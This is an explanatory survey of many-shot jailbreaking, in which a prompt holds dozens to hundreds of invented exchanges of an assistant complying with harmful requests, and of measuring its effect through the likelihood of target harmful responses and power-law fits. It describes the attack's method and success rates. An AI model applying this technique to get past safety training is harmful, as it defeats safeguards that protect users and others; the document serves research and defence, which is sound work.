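# Measuring how in-context examples weaken safety training: the likelihood of harmful responses

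## Safety training, in-context examples and token probabilities

Companies that build AI assistants train their language models to refuse harmful requests. A prompt can weaken this training by including examples of an assistant answering harmful questions before the real request, and the weakening tends to grow with the number of examples. Researchers can measure this effect by having the model write answers and counting the harmful ones. They can also use the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it is to produce a prewritten harmful answer, without generating any text.

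### Token probabilities

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given some text, the model returns a probability for every word that could follow. In their example, given "So long and thanks for", the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the software picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Once "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. This random choice is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers.

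The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12 words of a German title by Einstein.

The same numbers give the probability of a whole answer. The chain rule of probability, as the survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) sets out, splits the probability of a sequence into a product of next-token probabilities. For a prompt x and an answer of three tokens y₁, y₂, y₃:

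P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

The bar means "given". Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the answer tokens before it. For example, if the model gives "fish" a probability of 0.90 after "all the", the answer "all the fish" to the prompt above has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.90, or about 0.305. The 0.90 is invented, and the other two figures are from the textbook.

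Products of this kind shrink fast. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, although 0.5 is a rather confident guess for a single token. So researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

ln P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = ln P(y₁ | x) + ln P(y₂ | x, y₁) + ln P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

For "all the fish" the sum is −0.82 − 0.26 − 0.11 = −1.19, and for the 200-token answer it is about −139. Dropping the minus sign gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower for more likely answers. Doubling the probability always lowers the NLL by 0.69.

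The software runs the model over the prompt and the finished answer together and records the probability of the actual next token at each position. This requires no sampling, so the answer can be one that the model would almost never write by itself.

### In-context learning

The context is everything before the answer, including any worked examples in the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin give a harmless case from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Their prompt contains two computer science questions, each with the letter of an answer filled in, followed by a third with the answer left blank. The pattern makes a single letter the likely continuation, whereas the third question alone might have led to a paragraph of explanation. Each worked example is called a demonstration, or shot, so this is a 2-shot prompt.

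In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour in response to examples in its prompt. The examples change the activations inside the network but not its weights (the numbers that training sets). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made the idea prominent. It compared prompts with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as the model could take in, typically 10 to 100. On its collection of benchmarks, performance rose faster with model size when prompts had many demonstrations than when they had none, suggesting that larger models are better in-context learners.

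*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) formalizes the prompt as k pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ) and a new query, for which the model has to supply the answer that fits. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt and the preceding answer tokens. Because the demonstrations are part of the prompt, they can change every factor in this product. Comparing P(answer | question) with P(answer | demonstrations, question) shows how much they change the probability of the answer.

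Jurafsky and Martin point to studies in which in-context examples with wrong answers still improved results, and they conclude that the main benefit of examples seems to be showing the model the task and the output format. If so, examples affect how a model answers, including whether it answers at all, at least as much as they affect what it knows.

There is less agreement about how many examples are worth including. Jurafsky and Martin write that more examples seem to give diminishing returns and that too many can make a model overfit to them. Several studies from 2023 and 2024, cited in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), found that returns often diminish only after very many demonstrations. The useful number probably varies by task. For harmful answers, the measured effect keeps changing as the number of demonstrations rises into the hundreds.

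### Safety training

Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, using large amounts of it. They then usually fine-tune, align and prompt the model, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes. After pre-training alone, a model continues whatever text it receives, and harmful questions in its training data may well have been followed by answers. The tendency to refuse such questions comes mostly from the later stages.

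*SG-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of how well model safety carries over to new kinds of prompt, describes the main safety training methods. In preference training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare responses, partly on harmlessness, and training then raises the model's probability of generating the higher-scoring responses. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains directly on example responses. The developers of Llama 2 collected adversarial prompts and safe answers to them for this purpose.

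Both methods change the token probabilities described in the previous pages. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making refusals more likely makes other answers less likely. If the opening token of a refusal has a probability of 0.999 after a harmful request, all other opening tokens share the remaining 0.001. An answer that begins with one of them cannot have a probability above 0.001, however natural the rest of it is. The standard output layer of a language model never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero, so harmful answers remain possible after safety training, though very unlikely, and researchers can compute their probability and track how it changes.

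Researchers also knew of limits to safety training before anyone tried hundreds of demonstrations. *SG-Bench* notes that the training data cannot cover every type of prompt users will send. *Jailbroken* (2023) adds that developers typically train a model on several objectives at once, and that these can conflict.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

A prompt full of compliant answers to harmful requests conflicts with the model's safety training. Safety training changed the model's weights to make a refusal more likely, while the demonstrations in the context make compliance more likely because every assistant turn so far has complied. Both affect the same next-token probabilities, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Demonstrations can also make a model safer. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* used examples of unsafe behaviour to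 attack models and examples of safe behaviour to defend them.

Many-shot jailbreaking, the long version of the in-context attack, places dozens to hundreds of invented exchanges before the real request. In each exchange, an assistant complies with a harmful request. With enough of these examples, a model often answers a request it would refuse without them.

Anil and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, named the method, and they credit two groups with few-shot versions in 2023. A handful of examples usually isn't enough. On the tasks they tried with Anthropic's Claude 2.0, the attack failed entirely with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. They argue that ordinary safety training prevents the short version of the attack but not the long one.

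Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations became possible only with longer context windows. A context window is the amount of text that a model can process at once. At the start of 2023 it was around 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the study. The longest prompts in one of the study's experiments ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. If those prompts contained 256 demonstrations, each demonstration took about 270 tokens, and a 4,000-token window would have had room for fourteen. Llama 2, one of the models in the study, had a window of 4,096 tokens, so Anil and colleagues could only test it with fewer demonstrations.

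Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has put the growth of the longest windows at about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. Its table runs to June 2025, and these entries from it show the climb:

| Model | Release | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (basic version) | June 2023 | 4,000 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 100,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 2,000,000 |
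| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 |

The leading models of 2026 have not kept up that pace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's most capable model, and Google's *Long context* guide gives 1 million or more for many Gemini models. Windows of this size can still hold thousands of exchanges of the length estimated above, far more than the 256 that Anthropic tested. Researchers are still studying the effect. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) examined it in models with public weights and in others available only through a company's interface.

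A developer could eliminate the problem by shortening the context window or stopping the model from learning in context, but users want both long context windows and in-context learning. Anil and colleagues hypothesize that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanisms as harmless in-context learning, partly because, as demonstrations are added, answers on harmless tasks become more likely along the same kind of curve as harmful responses. If they are right, it may be hard to block the harmful kind of learning without damaging the useful kind. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* gives a compatible account, in which harmful demonstrations shift the model's internal representation of the request away from the region associated with refusal, somewhat like fine-tuning that lasts for one prompt.

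### Counting harmful answers and reading off probabilities

The obvious way to measure how in-context examples weaken safety training is to sample responses. A researcher builds prompts with 0, 5, 50 or 250 demonstrations, has the model answer many harmful requests at each count, and uses a classifier or a judge to decide which answers are harmful. The share of harmful answers is the harmful-response rate, which papers often report as the attack success rate. This rate directly measures what people care about, which is what the model writes.

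Counting harmful answers in a sample works poorly when they are rare. For example, a model might give a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, and once in 1,000 after a few demonstrations, a hundredfold increase. A researcher who samples 100 answers in each condition will most likely count zero both times, because even at one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in 100 tries is about 90%. Detecting the change requires a much larger sample, and the better the safety training, the larger the sample has to be.

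The alternative is to choose a harmful answer in advance, called the target response, and compute its negative log-likelihood (NLL) at each number of demonstrations. A hundredfold rise in the target's probability lowers the NLL by 4.6, whether that probability starts at one in 10⁶⁰ or one in 1,000. Anil and colleagues say they use log-probabilities to study how the effect grows because these change even while successful attacks are still very rare. The result is a smooth curve, which *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) notes can also be extrapolated to more demonstrations than a model's context window can hold.

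The method requires access to a model's token probabilities. Anil and colleagues left Google DeepMind's models out of one comparison because those models did not provide them.

The target response is one of an enormous number of possible harmful answers, so a model might comply nearly every time in different words and still give this exact text a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. Demonstrations also teach format and style, as the harmless examples showed, so a target response written in the same style could become far more probable while the model still refuses almost every time. A fall in NLL is a change in the model's predictions, but it is open to argument how much of that change is a loosening of safety training, how well it forecasts the answers a user would receive, and what it leaves out. These questions depend on the details of the measurement.

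## How the likelihood of a harmful response is computed and summarised

### The definition

The probability of one target response after one prompt depends heavily on the question and on which demonstrations happen to come before it. Anil and colleagues therefore average over many questions and many sets of demonstrations. Their definition of the negative log-likelihood is:

NLL = E[ −log P(a* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q*) ]

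with (q*, a*) ~ D* and (q₁, a₁), …, (qₙ, aₙ) ~ D

q* is the final question and a* is the target response to it. The pairs from (q₁, a₁) to (qₙ, aₙ) are the n demonstrations. P is the product of token probabilities from the chain rule, and the logarithm is natural. D and D* are distributions, in practice large pools of question-answer pairs. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", so the demonstrations come from D and the final pair comes from D*. E is the expected value, the average over all such draws.

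Anil and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which had learned to follow instructions but had no training in refusing, to write the harmful answers for their free-text datasets. One dataset holds about 10,000 harmful questions in four categories. Another pairs innocent questions with answers that insult the user. A third uses yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy.

In most experiments, D and D* are the same pool. The target then resembles the demonstrations in topic, length and style, and any of these similarities can lower the NLL. Anil and colleagues also tried demonstrations on different topics from the final question, but they reported those results as rates of harmful answers. Most published likelihood curves therefore describe the matched case, which is probably the easiest for the model to learn from.

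Anil and colleagues point out that their quantity is a cross-entropy, a standard measure of how well predictions fit data. A cross-entropy always splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the answers + mismatch between the model and the answers

The entropy is the unpredictability of the answers themselves. If the pool contains many differently worded answers to similar questions, the next wording is uncertain even for a perfect predictor. Demonstrations can reduce the mismatch but not the entropy. The entropy may be large for free text, but it is close to zero for yes/no questions where the "harmful" choice follows a consistent rule.

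### One pass, many measurements

A direct way to estimate the NLL would be to build a separate prompt for every number of demonstrations and run the model on each. Anil and colleagues use a cheaper procedure:

1. Shuffle all the question-answer pairs into one long list.
2. Take a slice of k consecutive pairs and join them into a single text.
3. Run the model over that text once and record the NLL of every token.
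4. Add up the token NLLs within each answer, leaving out the questions. This gives k sums.
5. Move the slice along by one pair and repeat.
6. Average the sums across slices, separately for each position in the slice.

This works because a language model of this kind predicts each token only from the text before it. The first answer in the slice has no demonstrations before it, the second has one, and the last has k − 1. So one forward pass (a single run of the network) over k pairs gives k measurements, each at a different number of demonstrations. At the earlier estimate of about 270 tokens per pair, a slice of 256 pairs has about 69,000 tokens, while separate prompts for every number of demonstrations from 0 to 255 would total about 8.9 million.

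The shortcut requires D and D* to be the same. Each answer is a target when the model predicts it and a demonstration for everything after it, so it has to belong to both pools.

With k = 256, neighbouring slices share 255 pairs, and each pair moves one place towards the front when the slice advances. The same answers therefore appear at nearly every number of demonstrations. Some answers are far less likely than others, so if the 10-shot and 100-shot averages came from different questions, part of the gap between them would be due to chance. Anil and colleagues say the overlap lowers the variance but introduces some bias, and that the estimator is consistent, meaning that it converges on the correct value as the data grow.

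Another drawback is that the slices aren't independent. If a few odd pairs land next to each other in the shuffle, they appear together in hundreds of slices, so 512 slices provide less information than 512 separately drawn prompts would.

Anil and colleagues used 512 data points for each category of harmful questions and 2,000 for each trait in the personality questions. They judged 512 enough for robust conclusions but published no error bars, arguing that it was better to use a fixed amount of computation to show the same trend in several datasets than to measure one dataset precisely. That seems fair for showing that a trend exists, but it gives readers little basis for judging whether two curves with similar slopes actually differ.

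*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* used a design that needs more computation but avoids some of these problems. It fixed 100 target pairs and put up to 48 demonstrations before each, adding two at a time and keeping the earlier ones in place. Every target is therefore measured at every length, and the study reports confidence intervals for its slopes. Because the target always comes last, each target needs a separate pass at each length, for a total of 2,500 passes per curve.

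### How many samples a count would need

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in N independent samples is (1 − p)^N. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, N has to be about 3/p. At p = 0.0001 that is about 30,000 samples, and a single harmful answer among them would still give a very poor estimate of p. Estimating p to within about 20% takes roughly 100 harmful answers, or about a million samples.

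Samples of ordinary size can miss changes in a low rate of harmful answers. Anil and colleagues sampled Claude 2.0's answers to questions about illegal or regulated goods and found no harmful ones at 1, 2, 4 or 8 shots, 0.39% at 16 and 11.72% at 32. These percentages are all multiples of 1/256, so each was probably calculated from 256 answers, which would make 0.39% a single answer. Zero out of 256 is compatible with any true rate up to about 1.2%, so we can't tell from the counts whether 8 shots had more effect than one. The NLL of the target responses in the same category, however, was already falling smoothly over this range.

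Likelihood has no sampling noise of this kind. The noise that remains comes from the choice of questions and demonstrations.

### Whole answers, single tokens and averages per token

Anil and colleagues add up the NLL over all the tokens of an answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat changes the probability by a factor of e, about 2.72. Their curves for answers to harmful questions lie between roughly 400 and 560 nats. A text with an NLL of 500 nats has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, so nobody will ever see the model produce it by chance. If demonstrations lower the NLL to 400, the text becomes about 10⁴³ times more likely but still has a probability of only 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Only the changes in NLL are informative, because the absolute values are almost useless for predicting what a user would see.

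Changes in the negative log-likelihood also need careful interpretation, because most of the sum depends on how the response is worded. If the opening token of a refusal has a probability of 0.999, as in the earlier example, any other opening token adds at least 6.9 nats, since −ln 0.001 = 6.9. Suppose the total for the whole answer is 500 nats. If demonstrations completely removed the refusal and changed nothing else, the total would drop to about 493, a fall of 1.4%. If they taught the model the vocabulary and layout of the target responses but didn't affect the refusal, the total could drop by much more. These numbers are invented, and a real refusal can also come later in an answer.

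Longer answers have higher total NLLs, so they dominate the average. Dividing each answer's NLL by its number of tokens removes this effect, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports its results this way. A 250-token answer with a total of 500 nats has a per-token NLL of 2.0, or a typical token probability of e⁻², about 14%. If the total is 400 nats, the per-token NLL is 1.6 and the typical probability is 20%. Per-token values are easier to picture and allow comparisons between datasets with answers of different lengths.

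Per-token values don't remove the problem of wording, since the opening of a refusal is still only a few tokens out of hundreds. They also depend on how a model splits text into tokens. If one model splits the answer into 250 tokens and another into 200, a total of 400 nats works out to 1.6 nats per token for the first and 2.0 for the second, although both models assign the text the same likelihood. The sum is therefore safer for comparing different models on the same text.

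Yes/no questions avoid most of this. In the personality tests, the target is a single short answer, so its NLL converts directly into the probability of the behaviour. An NLL of 0.69 means the model gives the undesirable answer half the time, and 0.01 means 99% of the time. Sampling and likelihood therefore measure nearly the same thing here. But the behaviour they test is narrower. Agreeing with a callous statement about oneself is very different from writing out harmful instructions, and a model could easily learn to do one without the other.

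### What averaging hides

The definition averages logarithms, which gives a different result from averaging probabilities. Suppose a model gives the target answer with probability 0.5 on one prompt and 0.000001 on another. The NLLs are 0.69 and 13.82, with a mean of 7.25. Converting that mean back to a probability gives e^(−7.25), or about 0.0007. The mean of the two probabilities is 0.25, more than 350 times as high.

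For yes/no questions, the arithmetic mean, 0.25, predicts how often the model would give the undesirable answer across the two prompts. The 0.0007 is a geometric mean, which a single prompt with a very low probability can pull down a long way. The geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, so converting a mean NLL into a probability understates the average probability unless every prompt has the same value.

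Changes in the mean NLL can also mislead. If the probability of a harmful response to one prompt rises from one in a million to one in a thousand while the other stays at 0.5, the mean NLL falls by 3.45, which looks like a large effect, but the mean probability barely moves from 0.25. If instead the other prompt's probability rises from 0.5 to 1, the mean probability doubles to 0.5, but the mean NLL falls by only 0.35. A curve of mean NLL is therefore most sensitive to the prompts on which the model is furthest from complying. This makes it more useful for early warning than for estimating how many requests would succeed today. Plotting the spread across prompts as well as the mean would help.

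### Reading the power law

Anil and colleagues summarise each curve of NLL against the number of shots n with three numbers, though other curve shapes can fit the same points:

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

The intercept C sets the height of the curve at few shots, the exponent α sets how fast it falls, and the floor K is the value it approaches as the number of shots grows. For example, for a yes/no question with C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the NLL at 16 shots is 10/√16 = 2.5, so the probability of the harmful answer is e^(−2.5), or 8%. The table gives this case and three variations, each with one number changed.

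| Parameters | 1 shot | 16 shots | 64 shots | 256 shots | Shots for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 10, α = 0.5, K = 0 | 0.005% | 8% | 29% | 54% | 208 |
| C = 20, α = 0.5, K = 0 | 0.0000002% | 0.7% | 8% | 29% | 833 |
| C = 10, α = 0.25, K = 0 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 3% | 8% | about 43,000 |
| C = 10, α = 0.5, K = 1 | 0.002% | 3% | 11% | 20% | never |

The last column comes from solving the formula for n. To reach an NLL of L, the prompt needs n = (C/(L − K))^(1/α) shots, and L is 0.69 for a probability of 50%. Doubling C multiplies the number of shots by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5. Halving α squares the number of shots when K is zero, so 208 shots become about 43,000.

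At 16 shots, the model with the doubled intercept and the model with the halved exponent both give the harmful answer 0.7% of the time. At 256 shots, the rate is 29% with the doubled intercept and 8% with the halved exponent. Testing only with short prompts wouldn't reveal this difference. This is why Anil and colleagues care so much about which parameter a defence changes. In their view, raising the intercept without changing the exponent only increases the number of shots the attack needs.

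The delay can be long, though. On logarithmic axes the intercept is ln C, and adding 1 to it multiplies the required shots by e^(1/α), which is 7.4 when α = 0.5. When α = 0.05, raising C by just 10% multiplies the required shots by 1.1²⁰, or nearly seven. If a model has a limited context window and a shallow curve, a modest increase in the intercept may be enough to protect it against this kind of prompt.

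Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as a measure of the zero-shot likelihood, which is the likelihood with no demonstrations. As written, the formula can't give this value, because n^(−α) becomes infinite at n = 0, and C + K is the value at n = 1. The mismatch may come only from how shots are counted. Their code stores results by position in the slice, and the answer in position 1 has no demonstrations before it. If the plots use position as the number of shots, the value at n = 1 is the zero-shot value.

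#### How a floor bends the line

Researchers usually plot these curves with logarithmic scales on both axes. When K is zero, taking logarithms gives

ln NLL = ln C − α·ln n

which is a straight line with slope −α. A positive K bends the line, because the curve flattens as it nears its floor. With C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 1, the slope is −0.45 at 1 shot, −0.36 at 16, −0.28 at 64 and −0.19 at 256. Someone who assumed that K was zero and drew a straight line from the first point to the last would get an exponent of about 0.34 instead of 0.5.

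Long answers can make this error much worse. Suppose that C = 100, α = 0.5 and K = 400, which puts the summed NLL in the range that Anil and colleagues found for harmful questions. The NLL then falls from 500 at 1 shot to 412.5 at 64. This curve is very shallow on a log-log plot, and a straight line through its ends has an exponent of about 0.05, a tenth of the true value. The part of the NLL that demonstrations can change still falls as quickly as in the first row of the table, but the total also includes 400 nats that they can't change.

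The safety implications of a floor also depend on the kind of answer. For a yes/no question, K = 1 caps the probability of the harmful answer at e⁻¹, or 37%, no matter how many demonstrations the prompt contains. For a long free-text answer, a floor of 400 nats may reflect only the entropy of the wording, so a model could have this floor even if it complied with every request.

The units of published slopes also need checking. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* plots the logarithm of the per-token NLL, and for one of its insult tests it gives an intercept of 0.37, a slope of −0.013 and a value of 0.29 at 48 shots, the largest number used. These figures are consistent if the horizontal axis counts doublings, because 48 is about 5.6 doublings from 1 and 0.37 − 0.013 × 5.6 is about 0.30. The slope is then the change per doubling, and α is about 0.04 if the vertical axis uses base-10 logarithms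 or about 0.02 if it uses natural ones. Comparing −0.013 with another study's exponent without this conversion would make the curve look flatter than it is.

Dividing by length does not change the exponent α if all answers have the same length. If every answer has 250 tokens, for example, switching from sums to per-token values only divides C and K by 250. When answer lengths vary, the two versions weight the answers differently, so the fitted exponents can differ somewhat.

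### Who can run the measurement

To compute these numbers for a free-text answer, a researcher has to give the model a finished text and get back the probability of each token in it. Anyone with the model's weights can do this. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model with public weights, and needed only one rented graphics processor for the evaluations. Anthropic did the same with its own model, Claude 2.0, but outsiders can't repeat that work because the code, data and models are proprietary.

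Whether researchers can compute the likelihood of a harmful response from a closed model depends on what the company's programming interface returns. Many interfaces that offer log-probabilities give them only for tokens the model has just generated, which doesn't help with a target response the model would almost never generate. OpenAI's documentation shows that access has become limited. Its older interface, described in *Create completion*, has one setting that returns the prompt along with the new text and another that returns log-probabilities. Scoring a supplied text would require both at once, and OpenAI doesn't state there whether they work together. The page names only three models, all old: GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, davinci-002 and babbage-002.

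OpenAI had already labelled this interface "legacy" in 2023, and said in *gpt 4 api general availability* that it had no plans to release new models on it. An unofficial list, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three remaining models. If that date is right, the interface has no named model left to test after it.

According to OpenAI, the newer chat interface returns log-probabilities only for output tokens. This rules out scoring long target responses but can be enough for a yes/no question. The researcher lets the model generate one token and looks up the probabilities of "yes" and "no" among the most likely tokens. OpenAI's *using logprobs* guide uses a similar method to sort news articles into categories. The restriction to output tokens may explain why Anil and colleagues used yes/no questions when they compared models from several companies.

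Reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer, make access harder still. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that support for settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. A user on the company's forum wrote in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that they got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but that log-probabilities weren't supported for reasoning output. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reports that GPT-5.4 returned them with reasoning off, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did not. But OpenAI's documentation says that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject requests to switch reasoning off. If the forum posts are right that reasoning is the cause, these models probably return no log-probabilities.

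Full access wouldn't completely solve the problem for such models, because the probability of an answer depends on the hidden reasoning before it. P(a* | prompt) is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced. A researcher could measure the answer's probability after one particular piece of reasoning, or after none, but neither is the quantity in the definition. Estimating the full average would require sampling many pieces of reasoning, which brings back some of the noise that the likelihood method was meant to avoid.

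Older results are also becoming impossible to check. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for gpt-4-1106-preview, the GPT-4 version that Anil and colleagues measured.

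## Scaling curves measured across models and tasks

Most of the published likelihood curves for harmful responses come from Anil and colleagues, and most of theirs describe Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. The table lists the main curves. The values are approximate, read from plot axes because the study has no table of NLLs or fitted exponents. Each range covers every curve on its plot, so a single curve may span only part of it.

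| Model | Target responses | Shots | NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B | Yes/no answers that show psychopathy | up to about 128 | 10 to 0.0001 |
| Claude 2.0 | Yes/no answers that show four other traits | up to about 128 | 10 to 0.001 |
| Claude 2.0 | Long answers to four categories of harmful request | 1 to 64 | 560 to 400 |
| Claude 2.0 | Insulting answers to innocent questions | 2 to 32 | 140 to 120 |
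| The base model of Claude 2.0 | Answers on six harmless benchmarks | up to about 128 | 1,000 to 1 |

### Yes/no questions across five models

The psychopathy questions are the only ones on which Anil and colleagues compared models from different companies. They measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the answer that shows the trait. The plot runs from an NLL of about 10, a probability of about 1 in 22,000, down to 0.0001, a probability of 99.99%. All five curves became straight on log-log axes once the prompts held enough demonstrations. Sampling gave consistent results, with about 128 demonstrations enough for every model to adopt the behaviour. This is doubtful for Llama 2, whose context window fits 128 demonstrations only if each is 32 tokens or fewer.

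The models came from four companies and differed in size and training, so a falling curve was probably a general feature of language models at the time rather than a result of one company's approach to safety training. Claude 2.0 also gave similar curves for narcissism, Machiavellianism, the belief that the ends justify the means, and the desire to acquire resources.

These curves are steep. One that fell from 10 to 0.0001 between 1 and 128 shots would have an average exponent of about 2.4, so each doubling of the number of shots would divide the NLL by about five. As the NLL drops from 10 to 1, the probability of the harmful answer rises from 0.005% to 37%, and at 0.1 it is 90%. The remaining three factors of ten make little difference to a user, because they only raise the probability from 90% to 99.99%.

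At that end of the plot, the NLL almost equals the probability of the harmless answer, since −ln(1 − ε) is close to ε when ε is small. A straight line there shows how quickly the remaining probability of a harmless answer falls. Anil and colleagues report that the curves straighten "with enough shots" but don't specify where this begins for each model. If a curve straightens only below an NLL of 0.1, its power law describes a model that already gives the harmful answer nine times out of ten, and would be a poor guide to the earlier stage, which matters more for safety.

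### Long answers to harmful requests

The curves for long answers look almost flat compared with those for the yes/no questions. As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 64, the summed NLL stayed between roughly 400 and 560 nats. A curve that fell from the top of this range to the bottom would drop by 29% and have an average exponent of about 0.08, a thirtieth of the figure for the yes/no questions.

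The exponent measures the proportional change in NLL, and most of a long answer's NLL comes from its wording. So a smaller exponent for long answers doesn't mean that demonstrations weaken safety training thirty times more slowly. A 160-nat fall in a long answer's NLL makes that answer about 10⁶⁹ times more likely, while a yes/no answer that starts at 1 in 22,000 can become at most 22,000 times more likely.

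The exponent also depends on the floor. A fall from 560 to 400 nats over 64 shots fits an exponent of 0.08 if the floor is zero, 0.35 if it is 350 nats and 0.68 if it is 390. These three curves differ by 20 to 40 nats at 8 shots, so readers could probably tell them apart with the underlying data. But without the fitted parameters, they can't compare the speed of learning on long answers with the speed on yes/no questions.

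The four categories of harmful request were violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. Anil and colleagues point out that the exponents were similar across categories even though the content was very different. This could mean that the demonstrations teach a general willingness to comply, which develops at the same speed whatever the topic. A more mundane explanation is that one helpful-only model wrote all the answers by the same procedure, so Claude 2.0 had much the same style and layout to pick up in each category. Despite the similar exponents, the rates of harmful answers at 205 shots ranged from 39% to 73%.

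A later measurement suggests that the similarity in Claude 2.0's exponents may depend on how Anthropic built its dataset. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* repeated the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and again found power laws. The replication isn't fully independent, as Nina Panickssery is an author of both studies, but it used three sets of harmful questions from different sources. With substitute labels for the speakers, the slopes per doubling of the demonstrations were −0.022, −0.007 and −0.003, with confidence intervals of ±0.002 or less. The steepest slope is about seven times the shallowest, although all three come from the same model answering harmful questions.

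### Model size

To study the effect of size, Anil and colleagues measured five models from the Claude 2.0 family, which they label from "tiny" to "huge" without giving parameter counts. Each model went through pre-training and then reinforcement learning. The larger models had larger exponents and tended to need fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful response.

This fits the GPT-3 paper's finding that larger models gain more from examples. The ability that helps a large model learn a harmless task from its prompt may also help it learn a harmful one faster. Anil and colleagues conclude that larger models may be even more susceptible to many-shot jailbreaking.

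The evidence that larger models learn at a faster rate is weaker than the evidence that they need fewer demonstrations, because a higher floor in the small models could produce the same pattern. For example, suppose two models both have C = 2 and α = 0.5, but the floor is 0 for the large model and 0.3 for the small one. Between 4 and 32 shots, the large model's NLL falls from 1.0 to 0.35 and the small model's from 1.3 to 0.65. Straight lines through these points on log-log axes give exponents of 0.5 and 0.33, so the small model appears to learn more slowly even though its NLL falls by the same number of nats.

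A floor of this kind would still matter in practice, because the small model would never give the harmful answer with full consistency. But it would point to a different cause, since the small model might predict less reliably in general while responding to the demonstrations just as quickly.

Comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of size, because models such as Mistral 7B and GPT-4 also differ in training data, safety training and almost everything else. Comparing different sizes within a family of models trained in the same way is the right design, but the family tested here comes from a single company. It also predates most of the safety training that current models have received, so a trend across its sizes can't be assumed to hold for the larger models that followed.

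### The format of the dialogue

Many-shot prompts normally label the speaker in each exchange. On the insults dataset, Anil and colleagues compared the standard labels with three alternatives. Changing the labels shifted the intercept substantially but left the exponent about the same.

Differences in slope would be hard to see in this experiment, because the plotted NLLs range only from about 120 to 140 nats and have no error bars. However, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports confidence intervals and found the same result on insults, with a slope of −0.013 ± 0.001 per doubling for both standard and substitute labels.

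The result didn't extend to harmful questions. On all three sets, substitute labels made the slope significantly flatter. Llama 3.1 8B is a much smaller and newer model than Claude 2.0, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. But the claim that format affects only the intercept is based on one kind of target response, an insulting reply to an innocent question, and it failed when researchers tested it on harmful questions, which safety training most directly concerns.

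### Harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues also measured in-context learning on six benchmarks that have nothing to do with safety:

- LogiQA tests logical reasoning about short passages.
- TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with a common falsehood.
- Winogrande asks which of two things an ambiguous sentence refers to.
- TriviaQA contains trivia questions.
- CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.
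- CREAK asks whether claims about particular people, places and things are true.

On all six, the negative log-likelihood of the target answers followed a power law in the number of demonstrations. Anil and colleagues consider this some evidence for their hypothesis that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism.

The hypothesis may well be right, but the shape of the curves is weak evidence for it because power laws are common in this area. As Anil and colleagues note, earlier research found that a model's loss on ordinary text falls as a power law with the number of preceding tokens, and another study found power laws when models predict physical systems from a record of their past states. If nearly everything a language model predicts in a long context follows this kind of curve, finding it for harmful responses does little to identify the mechanism behind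 them. The mathematical analysis by Anil and colleagues adds to the doubt because it describes two different mechanisms that both produce a power law.

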